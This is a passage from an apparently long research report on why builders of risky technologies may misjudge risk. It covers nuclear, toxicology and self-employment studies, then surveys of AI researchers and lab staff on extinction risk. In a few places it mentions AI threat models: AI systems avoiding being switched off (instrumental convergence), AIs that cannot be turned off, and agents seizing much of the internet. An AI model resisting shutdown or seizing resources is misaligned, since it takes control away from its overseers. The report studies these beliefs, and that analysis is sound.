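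This objection is serious for nuclear power. Women rate most risks higher than men, and Sjöberg (1996), in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, reports that people with less education and lower incomes also tend to give higher ratings. Among the British toxicologists discussed below, the difference between women and men was especially large for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. A workforce of mostly well-paid male graduates would therefore probably give lower nuclear risk estimates than the public, even if the job changed nobody's mind and nobody chose it because they thought it was safe.

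But demographic differences can't easily explain why experts rate some radiation risks lower than the public does and others higher. *Radiation risk perception* (2014), a Belgian study, compared 332 experts who are regularly exposed to radiation with 1,020 members of the public. The experts rated the risks of nuclear waste and an accident at a nuclear installation lower, but those of medical X-rays and natural radiation higher. Slovic's *The perception gap* (2012) describes a similar reversal as the general pattern, with most radiation experts more worried than the public about X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. If the experts' sex, income and education made them less worried in general, they should have rated X-rays lower too.

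Rowe and Wright's doubts about accuracy are harder to answer. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, a later paper, Wright, Bolger and Rowe identified only one earlier study that had checked experts' and the public's estimates against real death rates. Its 15 experts, from a mixture of fields, were closer to the true figures than the members of the public. That is weak evidence that an expert's lower estimate is the more accurate one.

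### The radon finding

Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg asked Swedish nuclear waste experts to rate many different hazards. The experts rated the risks of nuclear technology low, but according to Sjöberg, they rated non-nuclear risks, even radon in homes, about the same as the public did.

This is evidence against the idea that nuclear work attracts people who don't worry much about anything, since such people should have given low ratings to every risk. The experts don't seem to be relaxed about radiation in general either, since radon is a radiation hazard. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a short summary of this and later work by Sjöberg, concludes that expertise affects risk ratings only within a very narrow area. Outside that area, fear and a lack of control affect experts' ratings as they do everyone else's.

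The finding doesn't show why the experts rated the risks of nuclear technology low. They may have chosen the field because they already thought nuclear technology in particular was safe, or they may have come to think so because their salaries depended on the technology but not on radon being harmless.

Learning on the job could also explain this pattern. Radon causes lung cancer and in an ordinary year kills far more people than nuclear waste does, so a well-informed person should worry more about radon than about waste. If learning were the whole explanation, though, we would expect experts to rate the risk from radon higher than the public does. Slovic describes this result, but the Swedish experts' ratings only matched the public's. A better test would be to ask both radiologists and nuclear engineers about X-rays and nuclear waste. If each group worried less than the other about the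 source of radiation it works with, general knowledge of radiation could not explain the difference.

Some evidence of selection comes from people too young to be experts. In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (1992), Sjöberg suggests that experts may have formed their opinion of a risk first and then chosen their field partly because of it. In a survey of Swedish students aged 18 and 19 described in the paper, those taking science and technology courses were much less concerned about nuclear risks than those taking social science or humanities, and this difference was larger than the one between men and women. A large difference can therefore appear before people have jobs that give them a reason to play down the risk. But the survey can't show how much of the gap between experts and the public existed at that age, because most of the science students would never work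 in nuclear power and they had already had more science lessons than the others.

In the same paper, laypeople who knew more about a risk usually rated it lower, but the correlation was typically only about 0.2, so knowledge accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in their ratings. Experts know far more than well-informed laypeople, so their knowledge could have a larger effect.

### The same profession with different employers

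Comparing members of one profession who work for different employers removes many of the differences between experts and the public. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, made this comparison among 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people as in the Colorado and New Mexico survey. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than business consultants and those in federal organisations or private research laboratories.

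The federal government has large nuclear facilities in both states, so the split may depend more on who has a stake in nuclear work than on whether the employer is public or private. But a scientist worried about nuclear waste might well choose a university over a federal laboratory, so the comparison cannot rule out selection. Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Expert-Expert Gap*, interviewed South Korean nuclear experts in industry, universities, research institutes and ministries, and found that they too disagreed about how large the risks were.

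The most detailed comparison of experts by employer comes from toxicology. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and received 312 replies, about 116 of them from people in industry and 82 from people in universities. Respondents were generally not worried about most chemicals, but 80% called cigarette smoking a high risk and 50% said the same of asbestos. Nearly all (91%) rejected the idea that someone exposed to a cancer-causing chemical will probably get cancer, whereas earlier surveys had found that the public tends to treat even a tiny dose as dangerous. Knowledge of doses could therefore explain part of the gap between toxicologists and the public, but it is less likely to explain a gap between toxicologists with different employers.

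For six of the 29 hazards in the questionnaire, the share of respondents who saw a moderate or high risk was more than 15 percentage points higher in universities than in industry. No hazard had a gap that large in the other direction. Four of the six were nuclear reactors, prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution in the workplace, which someone paid by industry might have a motive to think safe. The other two were alcohol and suntanning. A toxicologist at a drug company has no obvious motive to think suntanning safe, so people in industry may have been less inclined to see danger in general. The radon finding makes that explanation unlikely for nuclear experts.

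Women gave higher risk ratings than men for almost every hazard, but their larger share of respondents in universities (38%, compared with 23% in industry) can't explain much of the gap. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, a 15-point larger share of women would raise the universities' figure by only 3 points. The kind of work could matter more, since academics spent more time on research and had less experience assessing risks.

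Gaps of this size also appeared between countries. British toxicologists were at least 15 percentage points less likely than those in a European survey to see a moderate or high risk in alcohol, road accidents and outdoor air pollution. Commercial interests seem unlikely to explain that difference, so a similar gap between toxicologists with different employers isn't strong evidence that those interests affect their answers.

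The answers that look most like motivated reasoning were about animal tests. Among toxicologists in industry, 52% agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. But only 30% agreed that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Among academics, the figures were 37% and 39%. Those in industry were more likely than academics to trust animal tests in general, but less likely to trust them when they found cancer, the result that would cost a manufacturer most.

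These results could also have innocent explanations. Agreement also fell among government toxicologists, who had no product to sell, from 50% to 35%. Most respondents (85.5%) thought that animal cancer studies overstate the risk to humans, because some effects occur only at high doses. People in industry had more experience of testing and may have been especially aware of this problem. The difference between industry and universities on the cancer question was also small enough to be due to chance. It was much larger in the original American survey, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive toxicology* (1992), where 22% of industry toxicologists trusted such a finding, compared with 49% of academics and 53% of government employees. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements also varied with their employer, gender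 and general outlook on society.

### Years in the job

If work changes people's estimates, those who have done it for longer should differ from newcomers. Two Brazilian studies by largely the same team appear to disagree about the direction. Cezar-Vaz, Rocha and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Perception and Occupational Accidents*, interviewed 221 petrol station workers and reported that those who had been in the job for less time perceived more risk. But their detailed figures don't show a steady decline. Adding up their results across different working hours gives these percentages of workers who said that each type of hazard was present:

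| Type of hazard | Up to 5 years (153 workers) | 5–10 years (27) | Over 10 years (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, such as fuel vapour | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Physical, such as cold and noise | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Physiological, such as poor posture | 67% | 59% | 55% |
| Biological, such as bacteria | 61% | 74% | 60% |

Only worry about physiological hazards falls steadily with years of service, and even that could be due to chance because the study included so few long-serving workers. When Cezar-Vaz and colleagues accounted for both years of service and weekly hours, they found no significant differences. The study is therefore weak evidence that experience makes people less worried.

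The evidence for a rise is somewhat better. Cezar-Vaz, Bonow and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Communication as a Tool for Training Apprentice Welders*, questioned 161 of the 162 apprentices in a training programme. Sixty had welded before, for an average of just over two years. Apprentices with more experience tended to name more hazards (a correlation of 0.26). The pattern held for physical hazards such as heat and physiological ones such as bad posture, but not for chemical or biological ones. This is roughly what one would expect if people learn from what happens to them, because a welder feels heat and back pain directly, while the harm from metal fumes may take years to appear.

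Accidents may be part of the reason. Apprentices who had had an accident named a median of nine hazards, while the others named seven. But among those who had welded before, the apprentices who had had an accident also had more experience, a median of 27 months against 12. Apprentices who had welded longer had had more chances to get burnt, so the study can't separate the effect of the burns from the effect of experience.

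In the British toxicology survey, Slovic and colleagues gave all the respondents the same results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical. Here too, those with more years of experimental work tended to see stronger evidence that the chemical caused cancer, although the correlation was only 0.19. People might get better at recognising hazards over a career, or those who believe that animal tests are informative might be more likely to keep doing them.

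Both Brazilian studies counted the hazards people recognised, rather than asking how likely or serious an injury would be. An experienced welder might name more hazards than a beginner and still be less afraid of them. This kind of problem is common in research on dangerous jobs. *Risk Perception and Safety Behaviors in High-risk Workers* (Priolo, Vignoli and Nielsen, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on front-line workers and found only seven that measured both how large people judged a risk to be and how they felt about it. If familiarity reduces fear but doesn't change the estimate, a study that measures only fear could reach the opposite conclusion from one that measures only the estimate.

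### How different causes produce the same figures

Even if risk estimates clearly fell with years of service, the decline could have several explanations. For example, new recruits at a chemical plant might put the yearly chance of a serious accident at 8% on average, while people who joined ten years ago put it at 7%.

This could be a selection effect if the plant used to recruit mainly from families who had worked there for generations and were less worried to begin with. It could be learning if ten years without an accident have lowered people's estimates. It could be motivated reasoning if people whose mortgage and pension depend on the plant have come to believe the risk is low because they want it to be.

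Selective leaving could also produce the difference. Suppose that half of the recruits of ten years ago put the risk at 10% and half at 6%, and that two-thirds of the more worried half have since left. There are now three people at 6% for every one at 10%, so the average is 7%, although nobody has changed their mind. The table shows the average estimates of the people recruited ten years ago under each explanation:

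| Explanation | All of them, on joining | Those who stayed, on joining | Those who stayed, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Learning on the job | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Motivated reasoning | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Selective leaving | 8% | 7% | 7% |

A survey taken once gives only the last column, which is the same in every row. If the plant had asked all its recruits on their first day about the risk, and had kept the answers of those who later left, it could identify selection and selective leaving, but it still could not tell learning from motivated reasoning.

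These causes can also hide one another. If burns make welders more worried and the most worried quit, a survey of those who remain might find no link between experience and perceived risk, even though the work changed many people's minds.

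## What surveys of AI researchers and laboratory staff show

For AI, the first question is whether builders' risk estimates are low at all. In surveys, AI researchers give lower estimates than some outsiders and higher estimates than others. The answer also depends on how the survey questions are worded and who counts as a builder.

The best-known estimate comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group on the long-term future of AI. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, 1,321 of them gave a median answer of 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The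 median in the December 2024 round was 10%, but one version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so comparing the rounds means little unless the wording is the same.

A 5% chance of extinction is not low by the standards of any other industry, nor is it clearly low compared with outsiders' estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which several groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The expert groups were small, and their estimates were too uncertain to rank the groups against one another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the superforecasters gave a higher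 figure than the experts, but for a much milder kind of disaster.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and her co-authors randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. Everyone also saw a question that told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how good or bad this would be in the long run. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an early version of the paper, reported these results:

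| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The last question assumed that very capable machines will exist, which should raise the estimate, yet the mean was little more than half the figure in the first row. For this question, people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good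 to extremely bad, which may have reminded them of the alternatives. A gap of a few percentage points between builders and outsiders is therefore meaningless unless both groups answered the same question.

The format of the answer may matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates who saw examples of unlikely events before estimating the risk from AI gave answers nearly a million times lower than graduates who did not. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, says the examples included a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and that these graduates had to answer in the form "1 in X". It replies that researchers have seen such a large effect only once, and that someone whose real guess was one in a million would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it is less reassuring about how firmly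 the survey's respondents hold their estimates, since only 10.3% of them had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed replies from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. The team did not ask for probability estimates. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only about 3% of the researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers.

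The 3% and 5% figures are compatible, although some people have taken the first as a correction to the second. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread false information could well name misinformation as the bigger worry. The London question shows what researchers have on their minds. The AI Impacts question asked them directly about extinction, so only its answers are risk estimates in the sense used here.

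### Who answers and who does not

The two teams also criticize each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own, and that the London team apparently did not try to reduce or measure bias in who replied.

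O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who started it. They analysed only the 4,260 who finished it and agreed to a consent statement, or 4% of those invited. AI Impacts counted everyone who answered at least one question and left out invitations that failed to arrive. Including those invitations would have made its rate 14%, still well above that of O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts also paid people $50 to take part, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing.

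The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, which leaves plenty of room for error. Of those who responded, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be under 5%. A difference of that size between respondents and nonrespondents would not be surprising, though it probably wouldn't bring the median close to zero.

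Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey's questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" view. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her.

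AI Impacts has some good evidence against the suspicion that worried people inflated the result. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people left when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median estimate of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

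This last check doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and reject the premise. AI Impacts asked people who had declined the 2024 survey why they did so, but only 12 replied. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that such objectors might make up about a tenth of non-respondents. Suppose that is right, that these objectors would all have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents resembled the participants. Then 53% of everyone invited would still have answered at least 5%, so the median would not have fallen below 5%.

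People in industry were 61% as common among the survey's respondents as among a sample of non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The survey is therefore weakest as evidence about the people most likely to be developing leading systems.

### Researchers and the public

AI researchers are more positive about AI than the public is. In the London survey, 9% of researchers said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of people in a 2023 survey of the British public. The researchers came from all over the world, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues when they analysed those based in the UK separately.

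But most of this gap may be about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When asked about harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Asking whether risks outweigh benefits doesn't show whether builders see less danger or see the same danger and expect more benefit. A study of entrepreneurs or nuclear engineers that asked only this question would have the same flaw.

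Two other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues describe fit this interpretation. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The scientists were also more likely to be simply positive (21%, compared with 4%). In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation.

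In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers nevertheless said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. This might be a fair expert judgement of popular ideas about killer robots, or a convenient way to dismiss criticism. The typical respondent still gave a 5% chance of extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues suggest their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. Their survey is weak evidence for this. It found that researchers have a wide range of worries, but it compared them mainly with the public, who were less enthusiastic about AI than the researchers were. A better test would compare the people who train models with the managers and investors who depend on their work.

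### Academics, industry and safety researchers

If a commercial stake lowers people's estimates of risk, AI researchers in industry should give lower estimates than academics. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both groups. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits; their median estimate for an extremely good outcome was 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. Karanam, a member of the London survey team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same proportion of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk as their main worry, but those in industry were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI.

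This is some evidence against a large effect of commercial employment on estimates of the worst outcomes. It would be stronger if the less worried industry researchers were as willing to answer surveys as the rest. "Industry" also includes many people who have little to do with frontier AI, such as those who build recommendation software for retailers. Many academics also have a stake, because their grants, reputations and future job offers depend on AI being a good thing to work on. Comparing two groups with similar stakes would show little difference even if the stake had a large effect on both.

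A smaller survey separates out safety researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were the average answers to some of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
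| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gap between safety researchers and the other two groups is very large, but the difference between academics and people in industry could easily be due to chance. If anything, people in industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. But the sample included fewer than 20 people from industry and at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

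Self-selection is the obvious explanation for the safety researchers' high risk estimates, because people who think the risk is small have little reason to spend their careers reducing it. Safety research could also have made them more worried, either because they learned more about the risk or because their job seems more important if the danger is great. A frontier lab that employs many safety researchers could therefore have a high average estimate even if the people who train its models are unworried.

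In the AI Impacts survey, more experienced researchers were less likely to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who did so was 57.8% among all respondents, 54.4% among those with five or more years in their field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with 20 or more. Motivated reasoning would lead us to expect this decline, but as in the example of the chemical plant, learning, selective leaving or differences between generations of recruits could also produce it. When Grace and colleagues measured seniority by the year people began their doctorates, the decline was smaller, and they concluded that seniority had little effect.

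### What staff at frontier labs have said

None of these surveys gives a usable estimate for frontier-lab staff. The 2026 study is typical, with only nine of them among its 272 experts. The best public evidence of what large numbers of them think is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

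The list of signatories had 1,134 names when a user of a code-sharing site copied it that day (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The software developer Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

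This list is hard to reconcile with the idea that builders as a group deny the danger, but the statement isn't a risk estimate. It asks for tools that would make slowing down possible and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, does not call for a stop or a pause. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it, the first group as sensible insurance and the second as the least the government should do. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, says he thinks it was worded so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He also says that many lab employees are "terrified", but the signatures alone can't show that.

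The signatories are also a self-selected group. The list shows nothing about colleagues who disagreed, did not care or never saw it. Some signatories, such as recruiters and account executives, are not builders in the sense used here. Most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI probably risked little by adding their names, since senior executives also signed. Still, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, signed anonymously.

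Google employs far more people than Anthropic but supplied about a third as many signatures. More worried people may choose to work at Anthropic, which would be selection. Staff there may also influence one another, as in Bénabou's model of realism and denial in groups. Or word of the statement may have spread better at Anthropic because it is smaller and works on little besides AI.

### What company leaders have said

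Leaders' published probabilities are even harder to compare, because they refer to different outcomes. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Field cites a 2023 post in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at under 1%. Both men had similar access to technical evidence and a large stake in AI, so neither factor alone can explain the large gap between their estimates.

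By September 2026, several AI leaders were publicly urging restraint. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei called for slowing frontier AI improvements whenever safeguards could not keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Amodei also warned that within a year, perhaps within six months, AI without adequate safeguards could be able to coordinate enough agents to seize much of the internet. The warning is alarming, especially from someone building AI, but the word "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

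A leader's public statements are also a poor guide to private belief. Like their staff, leaders may have motives to misstate the risk in either direction. Overstating it may help a company that is already ahead by building support for a slowdown that binds every company, while understating it may help a company avoid regulation. Surveys that promise anonymity should be more informative, even if they reach less influential people.

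### Expecting AI soon is not the same as expecting it to be safe

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid AI progress are more likely to enter the field, so experts will tend to predict human-level AI too early. This resembles the selection argument in this report, but it concerns beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive rather than how risky it is. The argument applies even more strongly to people who choose to work on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities, or AGI).

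In a collection of public predictions, the typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers, who expected it sooner than most outsiders. The predictions made since 2000 came from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and 12 other people. AI Impacts accepts that greater expertise could explain the differences. Rapid progress since then also makes it harder to argue that the people who expected AI early were the biased ones.

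Here "optimistic" means expecting AI soon, and someone who expects it soon may be more worried about it. The chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that very capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance of such AI by 2050 and a 5% chance that it would then be catastrophic, for an overall risk of 4%. A sceptical outsider who puts the first chance at 20% and the second at 15% gets 3%. The engineer's overall estimate is higher, even though the engineer thinks such AI is only a third as likely to be catastrophic if it exists.

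Selection of people who expect fast progress can therefore hide selection of people who expect AI to be safe. The London survey provides some evidence that expecting fast progress is linked to worry. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or control of AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. The first group was also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. If labs mainly attract people who expect AGI, they may employ more than their share of both worried and enthusiastic people.

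Field's safety researchers also fit this pattern, since they were the most confident that existing methods could produce superhuman AI and the least confident that people could switch it off. A survey could separate beliefs about speed from beliefs about danger by asking how likely very capable AI is by a certain date, and then how dangerous it would be if it existed. If people self-select only on how soon they expect such AI, groups should differ only in their answers to the first question.

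### Risks that builders have not examined

A researcher may also give a low estimate because they have never examined the risk, rather than because they judged it low before joining the field or changed their belief to suit the job. Field found that 63% of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rely on it.

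Experts who were less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to worry less. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the overall relationship was modest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

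Worried people may simply read more about safety. But the most concerned experts knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods, so they may overlook practical safeguards that engineers know well. Unworried engineers, in turn, may miss arguments about how future systems might behave.

Field's survey also included a small experiment. Each expert rated the same statements about AI before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three texts warned about dangerous technology, while the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had an effect, and results were similar across the four texts.

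If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for low estimates, a warning from a leading AI researcher should have raised them more than a news article did. But only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and a short passage can't replace months of study. The AI Impacts survey suggests that thinking about the risk has a moderate effect at most. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Even if thinking about the risk caused all of that difference, it would make the typical unworried researcher somewhat more worried but wouldn't turn them into a safety researcher.

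People can also choose not to examine a risk. One engineer may not have read about loss of control because they work on speeding up image recognition and nobody has suggested it. Another may have put off reading about it for years because they suspect they wouldn't like what they found. Both would give the same answers in a survey of what they know, but only the first is likely to read a report on the subject when a colleague hands them one.

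## Studies that follow the same people before, during and after

None of the surveys of AI researchers questioned the same people before and after they joined the field. Similar studies have followed people who start businesses and smokers who quit, and one team questioned climbers five times around a single visit to a gym. These people are not builders in the sense used here, and the risks they take fall mainly on themselves. But the studies show how following people over time can separate selection from the effect of taking part, and where the method fails.

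The earlier worked example separated the selection and work effects by comparing builders' answers before and after they joined with those of people who never did. Asking builders again after they leave shows whether the change lasts. In that example, builders put the chance of a disaster at 4% but would have said 6% without the job. If they went back to about 6% after moving to another industry, something about being in the job was probably lowering their estimates.

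### Britain's self-employed

Dawson and colleagues used 18 annual rounds of the British Household Panel Survey, which recruited about 12,000 people in 1991 and tried to interview them every year. In each round, people said whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially in a year's time, and how their finances compared with a year earlier. Researchers can therefore check one year's forecast against the next year's report.

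The researchers scored "worse" as −1, "the same" as 0 and "better" as 1, and subtracted the outcome from the forecast. Someone who expected to be better off and ended up worse off scores 2, and a positive average means that a group was too optimistic. They then sorted people by their past, present and future work:

| Group | Forecast "better" | Reported "better" a year later | Average forecast error | Adjusted difference from the never group in forecasting "better" |
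|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never: employees throughout | 34.0% | 33.4% | 0.138 | – |
| Future: employees who later became self-employed | 41.8% | 36.6% | 0.216 | +3.6 points |
| Entering: in their last year as employees | 42.8% | 37.4% | 0.225 | +5.9 points |
| Current: established in self-employment | 41.1% | 30.8% | 0.254 | +11.2 points |
| Leaving: in their last year of self-employment | 43.3% | 39.1% | 0.160 | +7.5 points |
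| Past: employees who used to be self-employed | 35.1% | 32.0% | 0.171 | +4.6 points |

The last column compares people of the same age, sex, education and marital status whose finances had gone equally well in the past year and seemed likely to go equally well in the next. In relative terms, the future self-employed were about 10% more likely than the never group to forecast an improvement, and the current self-employed were about 38% more likely. So some of the gap existed before people became self-employed, and the gap appears to have grown afterwards. Among those who had gone back to being employees, the gap was close to its size before self-employment.

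How much of the gap comes from selection depends on the measure. In the last column, the future group's lead is about a third of the current group's. By average forecast error, the future group is 0.078 above the never group and the current group is 0.116 above it, so two-thirds of the gap existed before entry. Dawson and colleagues tried several methods and report finding unusual optimism before entry with all of them. They found weaker evidence that optimism rose further after entry.

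The unadjusted share forecasting an improvement did not rise. Adjusting for age probably accounts for some of the rise in the adjusted figures, because the current self-employed were older on average than the future self-employed (44 compared with 35) and older people tended to be less optimistic. The current self-employed were also less likely than the future self-employed to forecast that things would get worse (6.4% compared with 10.3%).

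The future and current groups also contain partly different people. The current group includes only people who had been self-employed for at least a year and remained so for another. About 30% of people who become self-employed stop within a year, so the current group leaves out many who quickly found they had made a mistake. This is less of a worry because Dawson and colleagues report similar results from a version of the analysis that allowed for lasting differences between individuals.

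Motivated reasoning could explain why optimism falls after people leave self-employment, since they no longer need to believe in the business. But they are also forecasting something different. A shopkeeper predicts the shop's takings, and a year after closing it, the same person predicts a salary. The fall therefore also fits the theory that optimists choose work with more scope for optimism, which doesn't require anyone's general outlook to have changed.

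### When rational people look like optimists

Dawson and colleagues worried that people who later become self-employed might only seem optimistic, and they give an example of how this could happen. In an ordinary job, half of all workers would earn 100 and half would earn 50, but nobody knows at first which type they are. Both types would earn 60 on average in self-employment. Everyone starts in an ordinary job because the expected pay there is 75. After one period, the workers who expected 75 but earned 50 switch to self-employment because they would earn more there.

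In the first period, everyone forecast 75, which was the best forecast they could make with the information they had. Those who later became self-employed received 50, and the others received 100. A researcher who sorts people by that later decision will mistake the first group for optimists and the second for pessimists, because the decision depended on how their forecasts turned out.

Studies of risk could go wrong in the same way. Suppose some engineers join a nuclear company because a plant they inspected had far fewer faults than they expected. A researcher who later checks their old forecasts will find that these engineers had overestimated the number of faults, even if they had been no more fearful than other engineers.

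In the example, the two groups make identical forecasts and differ only in their outcomes. Dawson and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts alone. After the other adjustments, the future self-employed were still 3.1 points more likely than the never group to forecast an improvement, which the example cannot explain. But their finances turned out slightly worse than those of similar employees, so rational learning could still account for some of their apparent optimism.

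Another check compares employees who wanted to start a business with those who didn't. From the eighth round, the survey asked employees whether they would like to start one in the next 12 months. They answered in the same interview as they made their forecast, so later events couldn't affect which group they were in. Of those who said yes, 47% expected to be better off in a year, compared with 34% of those who said no. The finances of those who said yes turned out somewhat better (39% reported an improvement, compared with 34%), but this group remained more optimistic after Dawson and colleagues allowed for the difference.

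The three-point scale can also make rational people look biased. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of being better off, a 30% chance of no change and a 30% chance of being worse off. The sensible forecast is "better", which scores 1, but the average outcome is 0.1. For someone with a 40% chance of being worse off and a 30% chance of each other outcome, the sensible forecast scores −1 and the average outcome is −0.1. The two people's forecasts therefore differ by 2, although their average outcomes differ by only 0.2. Dawson and colleagues preferred to compare people with similar predicted outcomes for this reason, but a small difference in prospects that the prediction missed could still change the forecasts a lot.

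### Whether the optimists were wrong

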